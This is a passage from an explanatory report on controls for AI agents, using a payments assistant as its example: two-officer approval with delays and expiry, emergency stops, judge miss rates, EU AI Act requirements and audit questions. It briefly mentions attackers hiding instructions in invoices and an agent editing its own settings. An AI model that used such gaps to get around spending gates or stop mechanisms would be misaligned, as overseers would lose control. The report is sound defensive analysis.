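4. *Delay.* The gate accepts version 5 on Monday afternoon but doesn't apply it until Tuesday afternoon. It notifies everyone entitled to object, and any one of them can cancel the change.
5. *Payment.* On Tuesday the assistant pays the bill, and the gate records which version permitted it.
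6. *Expiry.* On Friday evening any unused permission lapses, and only the ordinary cap of 500 remains. Nobody has to remember to restore it.

The second officer is there to catch mistakes and fraud, so the author must not be able to approve under another account. The approver also needs enough time and information to avoid the fatigue of approving many requests. Signatures and version numbers keep anyone from altering the approved text or restoring an old version.

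The delay protects against deception that depends on urgency, and against someone who has stolen both officers' passwords. It works only if the notices reach people who will read them, so a 24-hour delay that starts on a Friday evening may achieve little. It also holds up payments in genuine emergencies, but a person can then pay the bill directly through the bank, which is safer than giving the assistant a way around the gate.

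One officer should be able to tighten the rules alone, with immediate effect. If the officer lowers the cap by mistake, a few payments will be late, while a mistaken increase could lose money permanently. This reasoning is weaker where a refusal can do serious harm, as with an agent that orders medicine for a hospital. An attacker with one officer's password could also lower the cap to zero, and the company would need the full process to raise it again, but that risk is usually acceptable for a payments assistant.

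An update to a judge can both tighten and loosen the rules, because the new version may catch some violations that the old one missed and miss others that it caught. Delaying the update would leave known weaknesses open. The operator can instead run both versions for a while and block whatever either flags. The combination allows nothing that the old judge would have blocked, so it counts as a tightening and can start at once. It will also block more harmless emails, so the operator will want to retire the old version. Retiring it is a loosening and should go through the full process.

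Exceptions need monitoring even when they expire. If the officers approve one for the plumber every month, the cap no longer suits the business and they should reconsider it openly. They can also set a ceiling that they can't exceed even if they all agree, much like one of Android's neverallow rules. The best place for it is the payment service, under an agreement that only the bank can alter.

An agent's permission to spend more should depend on evidence as well as signatures. Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, argues in a commentary for SC Media that companies should expand an agent's autonomy only after it has stayed within its existing permissions under realistic attacks. Karliner also wants companies to repeat the tests whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change materially. Pillar Security sells security for AI systems and so benefits from this advice, but it fits the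 evidence that small changes can greatly alter a judge's miss rate.

### Stopping the agent

An emergency stop should switch off the agent and leave the guardrails running. If the same switch disables both, pressing it could remove the spending cap while a payment process is still active.

The specialists in Help Net Security's account recommend acting on four layers at once:

- Revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions.
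- Block its outgoing network traffic.
- Disable its tools and preserve its current state.
- Restrict access to data and increase logging.

They also recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. Agents act within milliseconds, and an agent that receives a warning may not stop to reconsider as a person would. For the payments assistant, a suitable threshold might be three blocked transfers in an hour.

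The stop also has to work at the payment service, by revoking the credential and cancelling any payments the assistant has already scheduled. It should run on a different machine, under an account the assistant can't use, and it shouldn't depend on the assistant's harness. Any one of several people should be able to trigger it, but restarting the assistant should require two, because a restart restores permissions. Karliner advises companies to verify that they can revoke credentials and end an agent's work when necessary. The operator should include a scheduled payment in that test, since a stop can appear to work but leave one in place.

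### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but as of December 2026 its requirements on logging, human oversight and cybersecurity for "high-risk" systems don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed.

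The Act applies to systems already in use before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This could give some companies a reason to leave an old design alone, even when a change would make it safer.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines apply this test before a system goes on the market and assess agentic systems as a whole. An assistant intended to assess people's creditworthiness would fall within the listed high-risk uses, while one that pays suppliers' invoices probably would not.

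Three articles bear most directly on guardrails:

- *Logging.* Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications. The article doesn't require anyone to make the log unalterable or tamper-evident.
- *Human oversight.* The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system can disregard or reverse its output and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.
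- *Cybersecurity.* The European Commission's *Article 15* requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" covers an attacker who hides instructions in an invoice. It doesn't obviously cover an agent that edits its own settings without an attacker's help, or an operator who deliberately weakens a rule. So an operator could meet this part of Article 15 and still have a guardrail that the agent can change.

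None of the three articles requires a control that nobody can change. Article 14 would rule out an agent that nobody can stop, but it wouldn't prevent an operator from making the agent's payment cap permanent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), written before the postponement, concludes that a high-risk agent can't satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. On that reading, the Act is more about keeping changes traceable than preventing them.

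Another part of EU law goes further and expects guardrails to change. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited providers from offering systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The amending regulation lists runtime guardrails among the possible safeguards and expects providers to take corrective measures when people get around them. The ban covers generated content, not agents' actions, but a provider that made its safeguards impossible to update could have difficulty complying.

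The main American and Singaporean measures are voluntary. NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to develop standards for secure agents. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data in advance and to define when a person must approve its actions.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are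 due by 31 January 2027, so it is not yet known how strict the standards will be about changes to guardrails.

### When the supplier can change the model

Operators who rent a model depend on its supplier, which can repair weaknesses but can also change the model's behaviour without their agreement. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic brought this risk before the US courts.

Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability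 to influence its models was a security risk.

In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling for the government still stood in mid-November.

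The two sides in this case wanted different kinds of immutability. Anthropic wanted limits on use that the government, its customer, couldn't set aside, while the government objected to a system that its supplier could influence. A limit that the supplier controls protects against misuse by the customer but leaves the customer dependent on the supplier.

A company that uses the payments assistant faces a smaller version of the same problem. It could stay on one version of the model and approve each update itself, but it would then receive repairs later. Keeping the cap in a gate the company controls removes some of the conflict, because the supplier can update the model without touching the cap. This arrangement doesn't help with the personal-data rule if the judge comes from the same supplier.

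### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor can't learn much from a statement that a guardrail exists or that a company has tested it. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions on whether a company has documented a system's error rates and limits and recorded its robustness tests. These are sensible first questions, but an auditor also needs the documents and the numbers in them.

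The auditor should get the rules in the form the gate reads, with an explanation of which rules a program can decide and which need a judge. It helps to try awkward cases, such as two transfers on either side of midnight or a rule that produces an error, and compare the results with what the operator intended.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* describes compiling a complete inventory of an agent's external actions as the provider's most basic task. The auditor should ask for this inventory and for the check that applies to each action.

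The operator should report the miss rate and the false-block rate at the same threshold, along with the number of test cases. If a judge misses none of 100 violations, its true miss rate could still be about 3%, because a judge with that rate would catch all 100 nearly 5% of the time. By the same calculation, Tether's perfect result on 344 attacks is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 0.9%, even if future attacks resemble those in the test.

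The auditor should find out how many past violations the operator used to calibrate the threshold, where they came from and which version of the judge scored them. If the operator calibrated the judge on English emails and the assistant now also writes in Portuguese, the guarantee Ray describes doesn't cover the new emails.

The operator should list every component that could break the guarantee if it failed, along with its version and who can update it. The list should include outside suppliers and the clock that resets the daily totals. Components that update automatically deserve particular attention, because the version in use may no longer be the one the operator tested.

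The change history should let the auditor find who wrote and who approved each version of the policy, the reason for the change, and when it was approved and took effect. The auditor should ask for an explanation if a rule was loosened without a delay, a change was approved within seconds, the officers keep renewing an exception, or the gate was off or only logging for a period.

The auditor can test several of these answers at once by taking a payment of 1,800 from the bank's records and looking for the exception that permitted it. If there isn't one, the payment bypassed the gate, the gate failed, or someone changed the rules without following the process.
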